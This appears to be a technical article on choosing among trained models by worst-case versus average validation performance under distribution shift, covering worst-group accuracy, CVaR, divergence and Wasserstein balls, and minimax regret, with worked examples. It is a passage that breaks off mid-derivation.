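# Trade-offs between worst-case robustness and in-distribution accuracy in model selection

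## Choosing a model before knowing the data it will meet

Model selection means choosing which of several trained models to use. The usual rule is to keep the model with the best average score on data held out from training. This works well if the model is later used on similar data, but often it isn't, or nobody can tell in advance. For example, a hospital may adopt a diagnostic model built on another hospital's patients, or a translation system trained on news articles may end up handling social media posts. A more cautious rule is to consider the conditions that might plausibly come up and keep the model whose worst result across them is least bad. The two rules sometimes lead to different choices, in which case the cautious one gives up some accuracy on familiar data in return for protection against very poor results on unfamiliar data.

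### How ordinary selection works

A supervised model takes an input $x$, such as a photograph or a patient record, and predicts a label $y$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake. The *risk* of a model $f$ under a distribution $P$ is its expected loss on an example drawn at random from $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. We can't compute the risk exactly because we have only a finite sample from $P$. The average loss over the sample is the *empirical risk*. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the default way to train a model, minimizes this average on the training data.

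Developers rarely train just one model. Each learning rate, penalty strength or stopping point gives a different one, and these models form the *candidate pool*. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) counts the choice of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training), saved checkpoints and architecture variants as part of model selection. Training loss is a poor guide for choosing from the pool, since a flexible enough model can fit its training examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

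The developer splits the data into training, validation and test sets. The developer fits each candidate's parameters on the training set, then compares the candidates' scores on the validation set, which none of them trained on. The test set stays unused until the choice is final, because the winner's validation score is partly due to luck and tends to overstate how well it performs. Cross-validation repeats the split between training and validation several times and averages the results. *Ordinary validation* means choosing the candidate with the best average score on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, and *in-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on new data of that kind.

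Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, judge a selection procedure against the *oracle*, the best candidate. Nobody can identify the oracle with certainty, since it depends on the unknown distribution, but a good procedure should choose a candidate that performs almost as well. Here the comparison must use the *target distribution*, the distribution of the data the chosen model will be used on. The *selection regret* is the gap in performance on that distribution between the chosen candidate and the best one in the pool.

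Data splitting is popular because it assumes little. Arlot and Celisse note that it needs only that the data are i.i.d., meaning that all examples come independently from one distribution. This is a large assumption for someone choosing a model before deployment, because the future data must come from that distribution too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, and that it always requires some assumption about how the test data relate to the training data.

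### Three ways the data can change

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The contrast and brightness of the images change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not.

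A *change in group proportions*, or subpopulation shift, is narrower. The data are a mixture of groups, and only the proportions change, while the data within each group stay the same. For example, a model might be trained on mostly American English with a little British English, then used mostly by British people. A good average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on some groups. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications, reports a model that classifies land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

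In *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and labels changes. D2L's textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drink names in the United States, which vary by region, so the same word can mean something different a few states away. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the meaning of job titles also change over time.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) instead divides shifts into covariate, label and concept shift. In label shift, some labels become more common while the inputs belonging to each label stay the same. Mathematically, this is a change in group proportions with the labels as the groups. Real cases also mix the types. The satellite data in *WILDS* involve both new years and uneven regions, and several of its other datasets test models on hospitals or cameras that were absent from training.

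The type of shift determines how much a developer can learn from held-out data. If only group proportions change, each model's error within each group stays the same, so a developer who knows those errors can calculate the error for any future mixture. Covariate shift is harder. A validation set of daytime images, for example, shows little or nothing about how a model will perform at night. Similarly, *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) points out that data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that never occur in the emergency department. After a concept shift, the validation labels may be wrong for future data.

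A standard correction for covariate shift is to weight each validation example by how much more common it is in the target data than in the training data. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), ordinary cross-validation is biased under covariate shift, while the weighted version is unbiased once the sample is large enough. But calculating the weights requires knowledge of the target distribution, so they aren't available to someone who must choose a model before seeing any target data.

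### Robust validation and robust training

A developer who doesn't know the target distribution may still be able to specify a set of distributions that contains it. This set is the *ambiguity set* (called the "uncertainty set" in many papers). A model's *worst-case risk* is its highest expected loss over the distributions in the set, and *robust validation* means choosing the candidate with the lowest worst-case risk.

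The simplest ambiguity set contains every possible mixture of some predefined groups. A model's error on a mixture is a weighted average of its errors on the groups, so its worst-case error is its highest error on any single group. The model's accuracy on that group is called its *worst-group accuracy*. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses this set.

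Deciding how wide to make the set of distributions takes judgment. A set containing every distribution would be useless. For a yes/no task, it would include one in which every label is reversed, and the thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that the original and reversed tasks directly conflict. Sagawa and colleagues warn that even less extreme sets can produce models tuned to implausible worst cases. A set that is too narrow can leave out distributions the model will meet. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the images within the smallest groups of a bird-recognition dataset, a change that no reweighting of groups can represent. Most of the existing methods in the comparison then lost a good deal of their worst-group accuracy.

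Developers can also apply a worst-case criterion earlier, during training. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) trains a model to minimize worst-case risk over an ambiguity set, whereas ERM minimizes average risk. DRO is easy to confuse with robust validation because papers often use both, but robust validation only selects among models that have already been trained. A developer can use either without the other, by training with ERM and selecting by worst-group performance, or by training with DRO and selecting by average performance.

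Three DRO models from Sagawa and colleagues show why the second step needs separate attention. The models classified hair in celebrity photographs as blond or dark. Blond men, the smallest group, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples. The models differed in regularization, which is how strongly the training setup kept them from fitting the training data perfectly.

| DRO model | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
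|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 91.8% | 88.3% |

All three come from robust training, but anyone choosing among them by average accuracy would still pick the first, which is wrong on most examples in its worst group.

Even within a single training run, someone must choose which weights to keep. *GRIT* (2025), which proposes a training method based on pairs of examples, saved weights over runs of 100 epochs (passes through the data) and used validation to choose among them. Worst-group validation usually selected weights from the first seven epochs, while validation weighted toward the training distribution typically selected weights from epoch 35 or later. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz separated training from selection throughout their experiment. For each algorithm and test domain, they trained 20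 models with random hyperparameters and applied three selection rules. The first was ordinary validation on the training domains. The second scored each setting by its average, rather than worst, performance across domains held out of training. The third used data from the test domain itself, which they do not consider a valid way to run a benchmark.

Subbaswamy and colleagues separate the two steps completely. They take a finished model, as an outside reviewer would, and estimate its worst-case risk from existing evaluation data without retraining it.

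### Two models and two groups

In an invented example of this trade-off, a majority group makes up 90% of the data, a minority group makes up the other 10%, and the pool contains two models.

| | Error on majority | Error on minority | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3% | 30% | 5.7% | 30% |
| Model B | 6% | 12% | 6.6% | 12% |

Weighting each group by its share gives an average error of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.7% for A and 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 12 = 6.6% for B. Ordinary validation therefore selects A, while robust validation selects B because its worst-group error is lower. The *cost of robust selection* is the in-distribution accuracy lost by choosing the pool's worst-case winner instead of its in-distribution winner. Here it is 0.9 percentage points, in exchange for an 18-point reduction in worst-group error.

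In 10,000 cases with the original proportions, A makes 570 mistakes and B makes 660. B gets 270 more majority cases wrong and 180 fewer minority cases wrong, so it makes one and a half extra majority mistakes for each minority mistake it avoids. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on whether the proportions will hold.

Suppose the minority share in the target distribution is $p$. Model A's error is then 3 + 27$p$ percent and model B's is 6 + 6$p$ percent. The two are equal when 21$p$ = 3, so $p$ = 1/7, or about 14.3%. A is the better model below that share, and B is better above it. This break-even share is only about 4 percentage points above the original 10%. If the minority grew to half of the data, A would err on 16.5% of cases and B on 9%.

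B does at most 3 points worse than A, which happens when the minority is absent, while A does up to 18 points worse than B, which happens when the minority is the whole population. The 18-point gap overstates the case for B because it requires an extreme target distribution that few deployments will ever meet. A developer with good reason to think that the minority share will stay under one seventh can expect fewer mistakes from A throughout that range. Because both errors are linear in $p$, a developer who is unsure of the share and wants the fewest mistakes on average needs only its expected value. A is the better choice if that value is below one seventh, and B is better if it is above.

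The break-even share hardly matters if the worst-group column is read as a measure of fairness. Sagawa and colleagues give fairness as one reason to care about models that fail on particular groups. If the groups are groups of people, members of the minority face a 30% error rate under model A whatever their share of the population. *ProME* (2026), a paper on training when group labels are missing, similarly treats performance on the weakest group as deciding whether a model is usable at all. A developer who wants to protect the people in each group would choose B even if the proportions were guaranteed never to change. Arguments about robust selection can stay unresolved when one side is concerned with distribution shift and the other with fairness.

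### Why the cost is never negative

The size of the 0.9-point gap depended on the chosen numbers, but the robust winner can never have lower in-distribution error than the ordinary winner. Let $a$ be the ordinary winner in some pool, $b$ the robust winner, and $R_P$ the error on in-distribution data. Ordinary validation picks $a$ because $R_P(a) \le R_P(f)$ for every candidate $f$ in the pool. Since $b$ is one of those candidates, $R_P(b) \ge R_P(a)$, with equality only if $b$ is also the best model in distribution or ties for best. The same reasoning applied to worst-case risk shows that $a$ can never have a better worst case than $b$.

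The argument is nearly trivial, but it depends on two conditions. The scores must be exact, and with a finite validation set they are not, so noise can make the measured loss in average accuracy negative. The pool of models must also stay the same, which rules out most comparisons between training methods. On the bird-recognition task of Sagawa and colleagues, with a strong penalty on large weights, ERM reached 95.7% average accuracy and 21.3% on the worst group, while DRO with the same penalty reached 96.6% and 84.6%. Robust *training* raised both numbers, which doesn't contradict the argument because the two methods produced different models. If both models were in one pool, selecting by average accuracy would also pick the DRO model, so robust selection would lose no average accuracy.

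The average accuracy lost by choosing the robust winner therefore depends on which models are in the pool. If a third model with errors of 4% on the majority and 11% on the minority joins A and B, its average error is 4.7%, it wins under both rules, and the loss falls to zero. If the third model instead has errors of 2% and 35%, it averages 5.3% and becomes the ordinary winner. B remains the robust winner, and the loss rises to 1.3 points, although B is no less accurate than before. The definitions guarantee only that the loss is never negative. Theory and experiment are needed to determine how large it is in the pools people actually train, and how much accuracy the robust choice gains on the data the chosen model is later used on.

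## How a worst-case score is computed

To select a model by worst case, a developer calculates one score for each candidate from held-out data. As in ordinary validation, the developer runs the model on $n$ validation examples and records the losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$. Most worst-case scores are the highest weighted average of these losses that the ambiguity set allows, whereas ordinary validation weights the losses equally.

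These weights depend on the model, so each candidate has its own least favorable distribution. The difference between two models' worst-case scores may therefore not equal the difference between their scores on any single distribution.

### The maximum over named groups

The worst-group score is the highest average loss in any group, so every validation example needs a group label. It is an upper bound on the average loss for any mixture of the groups, but the loss can exceed it if the data within a group changes. The score is less precise when groups are small. For a group with 50 examples and a true error rate of 12%, the measured error rate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

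Under extra conditions, the score also covers some environments that are not mixtures of the known ones. In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) study how to predict a number from data that come from several environments. If the input distribution and the noise level are the same in every environment, the highest squared error over the known environments is also the highest over unseen environments whose true input-output curve is a weighted average of the known curves.

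If the data has no natural groups, a developer can construct some. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, sort examples by label value, split them into five equal groups, and score each model by its loss on the worst held-out group.

### The average of the worst losses

It's also possible to skip groups and work from the losses alone. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from portfolio management, is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the losses. For $\alpha$ = 10%, the developer sorts the losses and averages the top tenth. An equivalent formula is

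$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f) = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big]\right\}$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The best $\eta$ is the cutoff between the worst fraction and the rest.

Duchi and Namkoong explain that CVaR equals the expected loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least $\alpha$ of the data. Nobody has to name this subpopulation in advance. The only limit is that no example may count for more than $1/\alpha$ times its original weight, or ten times its original weight when $\alpha$ = 10%.

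The following invented models show how CVaR can reverse a ranking.

| | Losses on ten examples | Average | Worst fifth | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven model | nine of 0.1, one of 3.0 | 0.39 | 1.55 | 3.0 |
| Even model | ten of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The uneven model has the lower average loss, but the even model has the lower loss on the worst tenth, so the choice of model depends on which score is used. The even model also has the better score at every other $\alpha$ below 72.5%.

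The reversal requires a graded loss, one that penalizes some mistakes more than others. If the numbers are cross-entropy losses (the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label), then 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90%, 0.5 to 61% and 3.0 to 5%. On a task with two labels, the even model gets all ten examples right without much confidence, while the uneven model is confidently wrong once. Selecting by validation accuracy would therefore also have picked the even model, so the disagreement in the table comes partly from the choice of loss. When every mistake has the same loss, CVaR and some related scores rank classifiers in the same order as plain error, apart from ties.

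CVaR covers any shift that only makes existing examples more or less common, including shifts that change how labels relate to inputs. This breadth can be a drawback. If 5% of the validation labels are wrong, a good model will have high losses on those examples, and the 5% of examples with its highest losses may be mostly labeling errors.

### f-divergence balls

CVaR puts a hard cap on each example's weight. An alternative is to limit how far the weights depart from equality overall. An *f-divergence* measures the difference between a distribution $Q$ and the original distribution $P$:

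$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[f\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right]$$

The ratio $dQ/dP$ is how many times more common an example is under $Q$ than under $P$. The function $f$ is convex, with $f(1) = 0$ so that identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The ambiguity set is a "ball" of radius $\rho$, which contains every $Q$ with $D_f(Q\,\|\,P) \le \rho$. On a validation set, the developer looks for the nonnegative weights $q_1, \dots, q_n$ that make the weighted loss $\sum_i q_i\ell_i$ as large as possible, while adding up to 1 and satisfying $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(nq_i) \le \rho$.

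With a million examples, this means a search over a million weights. Duchi and Namkoong use a known dual formula that replaces them with two numbers:

$$\sup_{Q:\,D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\lambda\ge 0,\ \eta}\left\{\mathbb{E}_P\left[\lambda f^*\left(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\right)\right] + \lambda\rho + \eta\right\}$$

Here $f^*(s) = \sup_t\{st - f(t)\}$, $\lambda$ sets how heavily divergence is penalized, and $\eta$ enforces the constraint that the weights sum to 1.

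For the chi-square divergence, $f(t) = (t-1)^2/2$, only $\eta$ remains:

$$\inf_{\eta}\left\{\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]} + \eta\right\}$$

If the radius is small enough that no weight falls to zero, the worst-case score equals the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the losses. The uneven model has a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so with $\rho$ = 0.5 its score is 0.39 + 0.87 = 1.26. The weight on its one bad example rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the other nine examples share the remaining 0.6, so the weighted loss is 0.4 × 3.0 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.26. The even model's losses don't vary, so its score is 0.5 at any radius, which is better than the uneven model's score once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.008. At $\rho$ = 4.5 all the weight is on the bad example, and the uneven model scores 3.0, the same as under the worst-tenth rule.

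The choice of $f$ affects how much the score depends on extreme losses. Duchi and Namkoong study a family in which $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$. At a given radius, a larger $k$ penalizes large weights more, which shrinks the ball and lowers the score. CVaR is a limiting case in which the penalty is zero up to the cap and infinite beyond it.

### Wasserstein balls

Reweighting can't produce an input that the validation set lacks. A classifier that gets every validation example right has a worst-case error of zero under CVaR and under any f-divergence ball, even if a slight blur would change half its answers. A *Wasserstein ball* covers shifts like blur because it also includes distributions with altered inputs.

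The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that examples must travel to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\|z-z'\|$$

Each $\pi$ is a plan that pairs examples from $P$ with examples from $Q$. A common variant, $W_2$, squares the distances before averaging and takes the square root of the result. To calculate the score, the developer needs the model, the validation examples, a measure of distance and a radius $\varepsilon$. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) describes a worst case that consists of the sample points themselves, shifted within a total distance budget. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) gives the dual formula, which for a validation set is

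$$\sup_{Q\ \text{in the ball}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\mu\ge 0}\left\{\mu\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sup_{x}\big(\ell(x) - \mu\,c(x,z_i)\big)\right\}$$

where $c(x,z_i)$ is the cost of moving example $z_i$ to $x$, and $\mu$ is a price per unit of movement.

Suppose a classifier gets ten points right, and they lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.0 from its decision boundary. An average movement of 0.06 allows a total of 0.6. Pushing the three nearest points across the boundary causes the most errors and uses up 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the worst-case error is 30%. The dual gives the same answer. With a penalty of 3 per unit of movement, only the points closer than one third give a net gain when moved, and their gains are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. These add 0.12 to the average, and the term for the allowed movement adds 3 × 0.06 = 0.18, for a total of 0.30. A second classifier that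 also gets ten points right, all 0.5 from the boundary, has a worst-case error of 12% with the same allowed movement, although ordinary validation would give both classifiers the same accuracy.

A budget on the average distance moved lets some points move far while others stay put. The infinity-Wasserstein ball instead lets each point move at most a distance $r$. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), the worst-case expected loss over this ball equals the average *adversarial loss*, where an example's adversarial loss is the highest loss at any input within $r$ of it. Adversarial training, a method for making models resist small malicious changes to their inputs, is designed to reduce this average.

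The extra coverage makes the score harder to calculate. Someone must decide what counts as a small movement, and a small difference in pixel values may not match a small difference in meaning. The formula also requires searching over inputs for every example. Duchi and Namkoong note that workable reformulations exist only in restrictive settings. For a neural network, the search may find a bad input without finding the worst one, in which case the reported score is too low.

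### Worst subpopulations on chosen attributes

When outcomes are partly random, CVaR on individual losses partly measures bad luck. The worst tenth of patients will include many whose outcomes nobody could have predicted, and no real hospital would admit only that tenth. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) avoids much of this problem by defining subpopulations only through chosen attributes $Z$, such as age and race. It takes the expected loss for each value of $Z$, written $\mu(Z) = \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid Z]$, and applies CVaR to those expected losses.

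Their example is a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its squared error varies much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone, so listing groups by each attribute separately would miss some of the worst cases. They set $\alpha$ to 5%, the share of patients in the smallest racial group aged 50 or over.

The difficulty is that the data contain individual losses but not $\mu(Z)$, so the procedure must estimate it:

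1. Split the evaluation data into several parts. On all but one part, fit a second model that predicts the first model's loss from $Z$.
2. On the remaining part, select the fraction $\alpha$ with the highest predicted losses and average those predictions.
3. Add the average gap between actual and predicted loss among the selected examples. If the predictions average 0.40 and the actual losses average 0.46, add 0.06.
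4. Repeat with each part in turn and average the results.

Statisticians call the third step *debiasing*. Without it, errors in the second model would carry directly into the score. Li and colleagues also reverse the calculation, so that a developer can set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. By this measure, a model that meets the limit for subpopulations as small as 5% of the population is safer than one that meets it only down to 40%.

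Subbaswamy and colleagues let some variables shift while others stay fixed. For example, doctors at another hospital may order a blood test less often for the same kinds of patients. The method holds the distribution of patient characteristics fixed and, among patients who share them, selects the test-ordering patterns with the highest expected loss. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the features of a real diagnostic model shift, the worst-case subset had a very different age distribution from the original data, but it had the same age distribution when they let only test ordering shift. Li and colleagues argue that the correction in the estimator behind these results does not remove the bias and that the estimator's proof contains errors.

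### Whether the noisiest group should decide

Averaging within attributes evens out chance errors on individuals, but some groups are still harder to predict than others. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, describe an emergency room with two kinds of patients. One kind has very noisy outcomes but almost never needs intensive treatment. The other is easier to predict but has widely varying treatment needs. A worst case over prediction losses puts most of its weight on the noisy patients, even though almost any prediction leads to a good decision about them.

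The general objection to worst-case risk is that it favors whichever model does best on the noisiest group, even if that model is only slightly better there and much worse elsewhere. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) raises the same concern about medical studies, where a few noisy sites can dominate the result.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, respond by subtracting the best achievable loss in each distribution before taking the maximum. A model's *worst-case regret* over an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ is

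$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\left[R_P(f) - \inf_{g\in\mathcal{F}}R_P(g)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration. If $\mathcal{F}$ is just the candidate pool, this is the highest selection regret that the developer could suffer by choosing $f$.

Suppose that even the best possible model makes errors on 30% of a noisy group and 2% of a quiet one.

| | Error on noisy group | Error on quiet group | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
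|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 30% | 2% | | |
| Model C | 30% | 14% | 30% | 12 points |
| Model D | 33% | 3% | 33% | 3 points |

Model C has the lowest worst-case risk, but model D has the lowest worst-case regret. C's error rate is 3 points lower than D's in the noisy group and 11 points higher in the quiet one, so C makes fewer errors overall only if the noisy group exceeds about 79% of the population.

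With named groups, regret is no harder to maximize than risk. Freni and colleagues prove for squared error that the highest regret over all mixtures of the groups equals the highest regret on any single group. Because the same predictor must be used for every group in a mixture, its loss can't be lower than the weighted average of the best losses that separate predictors could achieve. Regret on a mixture therefore never exceeds the weighted average of the group regrets. They also show that if the model class contains the true curve for each group, changing a group's noise level doesn't change any model's worst-case regret.

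The developer can also compute regret with CVaR. Following a formula in Agarwal and Zhang, the developer subtracts a rival's loss from the candidate's loss on each example, averages the worst fraction of these differences, and repeats this for every rival in the pool. If the pool contains only the uneven and even models and the developer averages the worst tenth, the uneven model's regret is 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the even model's is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The even model still scores better, because here the uneven model's high loss was avoidable.

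Training to minimize worst-case risk and training to minimize worst-case regret can also produce different models. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) compares the two over $W_2$ balls. When the number of outputs is small, minimizing worst-case risk gives regret within a constant factor of the best possible. When there are many inputs and outputs, its regret can exceed the best possible by a factor that grows with their number. As the radius goes to zero, minimizing worst-case risk, and even ERM, gives regret within a constant factor of the best possible.

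Regret isn't always the better criterion. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and two distributions. The models' losses are 0 and 1 for the first, 0.5 and 0.9 for the second, and slightly over 0.5 and 0.4 for the third. Worst-case regret selects the second model, while worst-case risk selects the third, which they call arguably the right choice. The third model's loss is almost the same as the second's on one distribution and 0.5 lower on the other. Regret selects the second only because the first model, which neither criterion selects, lowers the benchmark on one distribution to 0, far below the losses of the other two. Without the first model, regret selects the third as well. A developer who uses regret within a pool should therefore check whether the presence of a specialized candidate changes which of the others is selected.

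There is also a fairness objection. People in the noisy group face more errors under model D, and knowing that most of those errors were unavoidable may not comfort them. Which errors are unavoidable also depends on the available information. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, prove that recording more tests for the same patients can lower the best achievable loss but never raise it, provided that the model can ignore the extra tests. A group may therefore look noisy only because the hospital measured less about it.

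### Estimating the best achievable loss

The calculation for models C and D took the figures of 30% and 2% as given. In practice, a developer sees only the losses of models that someone has trained. The lowest of these may overestimate the lowest achievable loss, because a better model could exist. Fitting a new model to the group and measuring its loss on the same data tends to underestimate it, because the model partly fits the noise. Agarwal and Zhang's sample version of regret uses a separate best model for every distribution in the ambiguity set, all fitted to one dataset. The distributions that matter most may be those with the fewest examples.

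Konti and colleagues estimate the best achievable loss for each group by nested cross-validation. They use the inner round to choose a model architecture and the outer round to measure its loss on patients not used in that choice. They then subtract a margin for sampling error, estimated by repeatedly resampling the held-out losses. This guards against an estimate that is too high, which would understate the group's avoidable loss.

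For small groups, the margin subtracted from the estimate can be larger than what is left. In a heart disease dataset from four hospitals, subtracting the margin lowered the estimate for the Swiss hospital, which had 123 patients, from 0.237 to 0.027. When the hospitals had no features in common, training on worst-group regret with these estimates gave a worst-group regret of 0.219, higher than the 0.178 to 0.201 for the competing methods. The authors say that likely reasons include unreliable estimates for the smallest hospitals and another component of their method.

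If the estimates of best achievable error were off by the same amount in every group, all the regrets would shift equally and the choice of model would stay the same. The choice can change when the errors differ between groups. For example, if the developer estimated the best achievable error in the noisy group at below 21% instead of 30%, model D's worst-case regret would exceed 12 points and the developer would choose model C again. When the estimate is close to zero, a group's regret almost equals its raw loss, so a small, noisy group with a wide margin of error can determine which model is selected, much as it would under worst-case risk.

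## What determines the loss of in-distribution accuracy

The phrase "price of robustness" comes from the title of a paper by Bertsimas and Sim (2004) on optimization with uncertain data. It refers to the ordinary performance that a decision maker gives up for protection against bad cases. The in-distribution accuracy lost through robust selection is one example. A model with a single adjustable number is enough to show what causes this loss.

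### A model that predicts one number

Suppose a model must make the same prediction $c$ for everyone. The right answer is 0 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%, and the loss is the squared error. The majority's loss is $c^2$, the minority's is $(1-c)^2$, and the average is

$$0.9c^2 + 0.1(1-c)^2 = 0.09 + (c-0.1)^2$$

| Prediction | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
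| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A prediction of 0.1 has the lowest average loss, and 0.5 has the lowest worst-group loss. Moving from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 0.16 to the average loss, but the early steps add less and reduce the minority's loss more. The step from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.01 to the average loss and cuts the minority's loss by 0.17, while the step from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.07 and cuts the minority's loss by only 0.11.

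The width of the ambiguity set determines how far the prediction moves. Under CVaR, the best prediction is $0.1/\alpha$ as long as $\alpha$ is at least 20%, so $\alpha$ = 50% gives 0.2 and $\alpha$ = 20% gives 0.5. Reducing $\alpha$ below 20% does not move the prediction further, because the majority has the higher loss when the prediction is above 0.5. Duchi and Namkoong prove a similar result for any finite number of groups with normally distributed outcomes. As $\alpha$ shrinks from 1 toward zero, the CVaR solution moves from the overall mean to the point that minimizes the distance to the farthest group mean, even though the procedure does not use the group labels.

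A model that can tell the groups apart can predict 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority. It then has no loss on either group and is the best choice under both rules. The 0.16 increase in average loss therefore comes from making one prediction for two groups that need different ones. A real model may have to do this because it lacks the input that separates the groups or is too simple to use it. The restriction can also be legal. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act is commonly read as barring lenders from using different predictive models for different groups.

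Duchi and Namkoong give a regression example in which robustness does not increase average risk. The true relation and the model are both linear, and the noise at every input is symmetric with a single peak. For any threshold, other coefficients are then at least as likely as the true ones to produce an error above it. The true coefficients therefore minimize both the average risk and the worst-case risk over every f-divergence ball. This result assumes unlimited data. On a finite sample, robust fitting may estimate the coefficients less precisely than ordinary least squares does.

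Noise can change how much the minimax prediction raises the average loss, even when the groups' ideal predictions stay the same. Suppose the minority's outcomes vary around 1 with a variance of 1. The best average prediction is still 0.1, but the minority's loss becomes $(1-c)^2 + 1$, which is at least as high as the majority's for every prediction between 0 and 1. The minimax prediction is therefore 1, and the increase in average loss goes from 0.16 to 0.81. If the noise is in the majority instead, with a variance of 0.8, both groups have a loss of 0.81 at the prediction 0.1, and the increase is zero. For linear regression, Fallah and colleagues give a condition under which a model with equal losses lies between the two groups' own best models. The difference between the groups' noise variances must be no larger than the extra loss that either group would have under the other's best model.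 In the one-number example that extra loss is 1, so a minority noise variance above 1 violates the condition.

### Why a little robustness is cheap

The first step, from 0.1 to 0.2, adds little to the average loss compared with what it takes off the minority's, as small steps away from the minimum of the average loss generally do. The average loss is at its minimum at 0.1, so its curve is flat there, while the minority's loss is still falling steeply. A step of size $t$ from 0.1 adds $t^2$ to the average loss and takes $1.8t - t^2$ off the minority's. For example, a step of 0.01 raises the average loss by 0.0001 and lowers the minority's by 0.0179.

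Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove a general version in which the benefit is a lower variance of the losses. Their robust problem, rewritten here for losses instead of rewards, is

$$\min_\theta \max_Q \left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta] - \frac{1}{\delta}D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The adversary can choose any distribution $Q$ but pays a penalty for moving away from $P$. A larger $\delta$ weakens the penalty and makes the solution more robust, and as $\delta$ approaches zero the problem becomes ERM. For small $\delta$ and the chi-square divergence, the quantity to minimize is approximately $R(\theta) + \frac{\delta}{2}V(\theta)$, where $R$ is the mean loss and $V$ is the variance of the losses.

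Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters with the lowest mean loss. Moving them by a small vector $s$ raises the mean loss by about $\frac{1}{2}s^\top H s$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. There is no first-order term because the slope of $R$ is zero at its minimum. The variance has no reason to be at its own minimum there, so it changes by about $g^\top s$, where $g$ is its slope. The best move is the one that minimizes $\frac{1}{2}s^\top H s + \frac{\delta}{2}g^\top s$, which is $s = -\frac{\delta}{2}H^{-1}g$. Substituting it gives

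$$\text{rise in mean loss} \approx \frac{\delta^2}{8}\,g^\top H^{-1}g, \qquad \text{fall in variance} \approx \frac{\delta}{2}\,g^\top H^{-1}g$$

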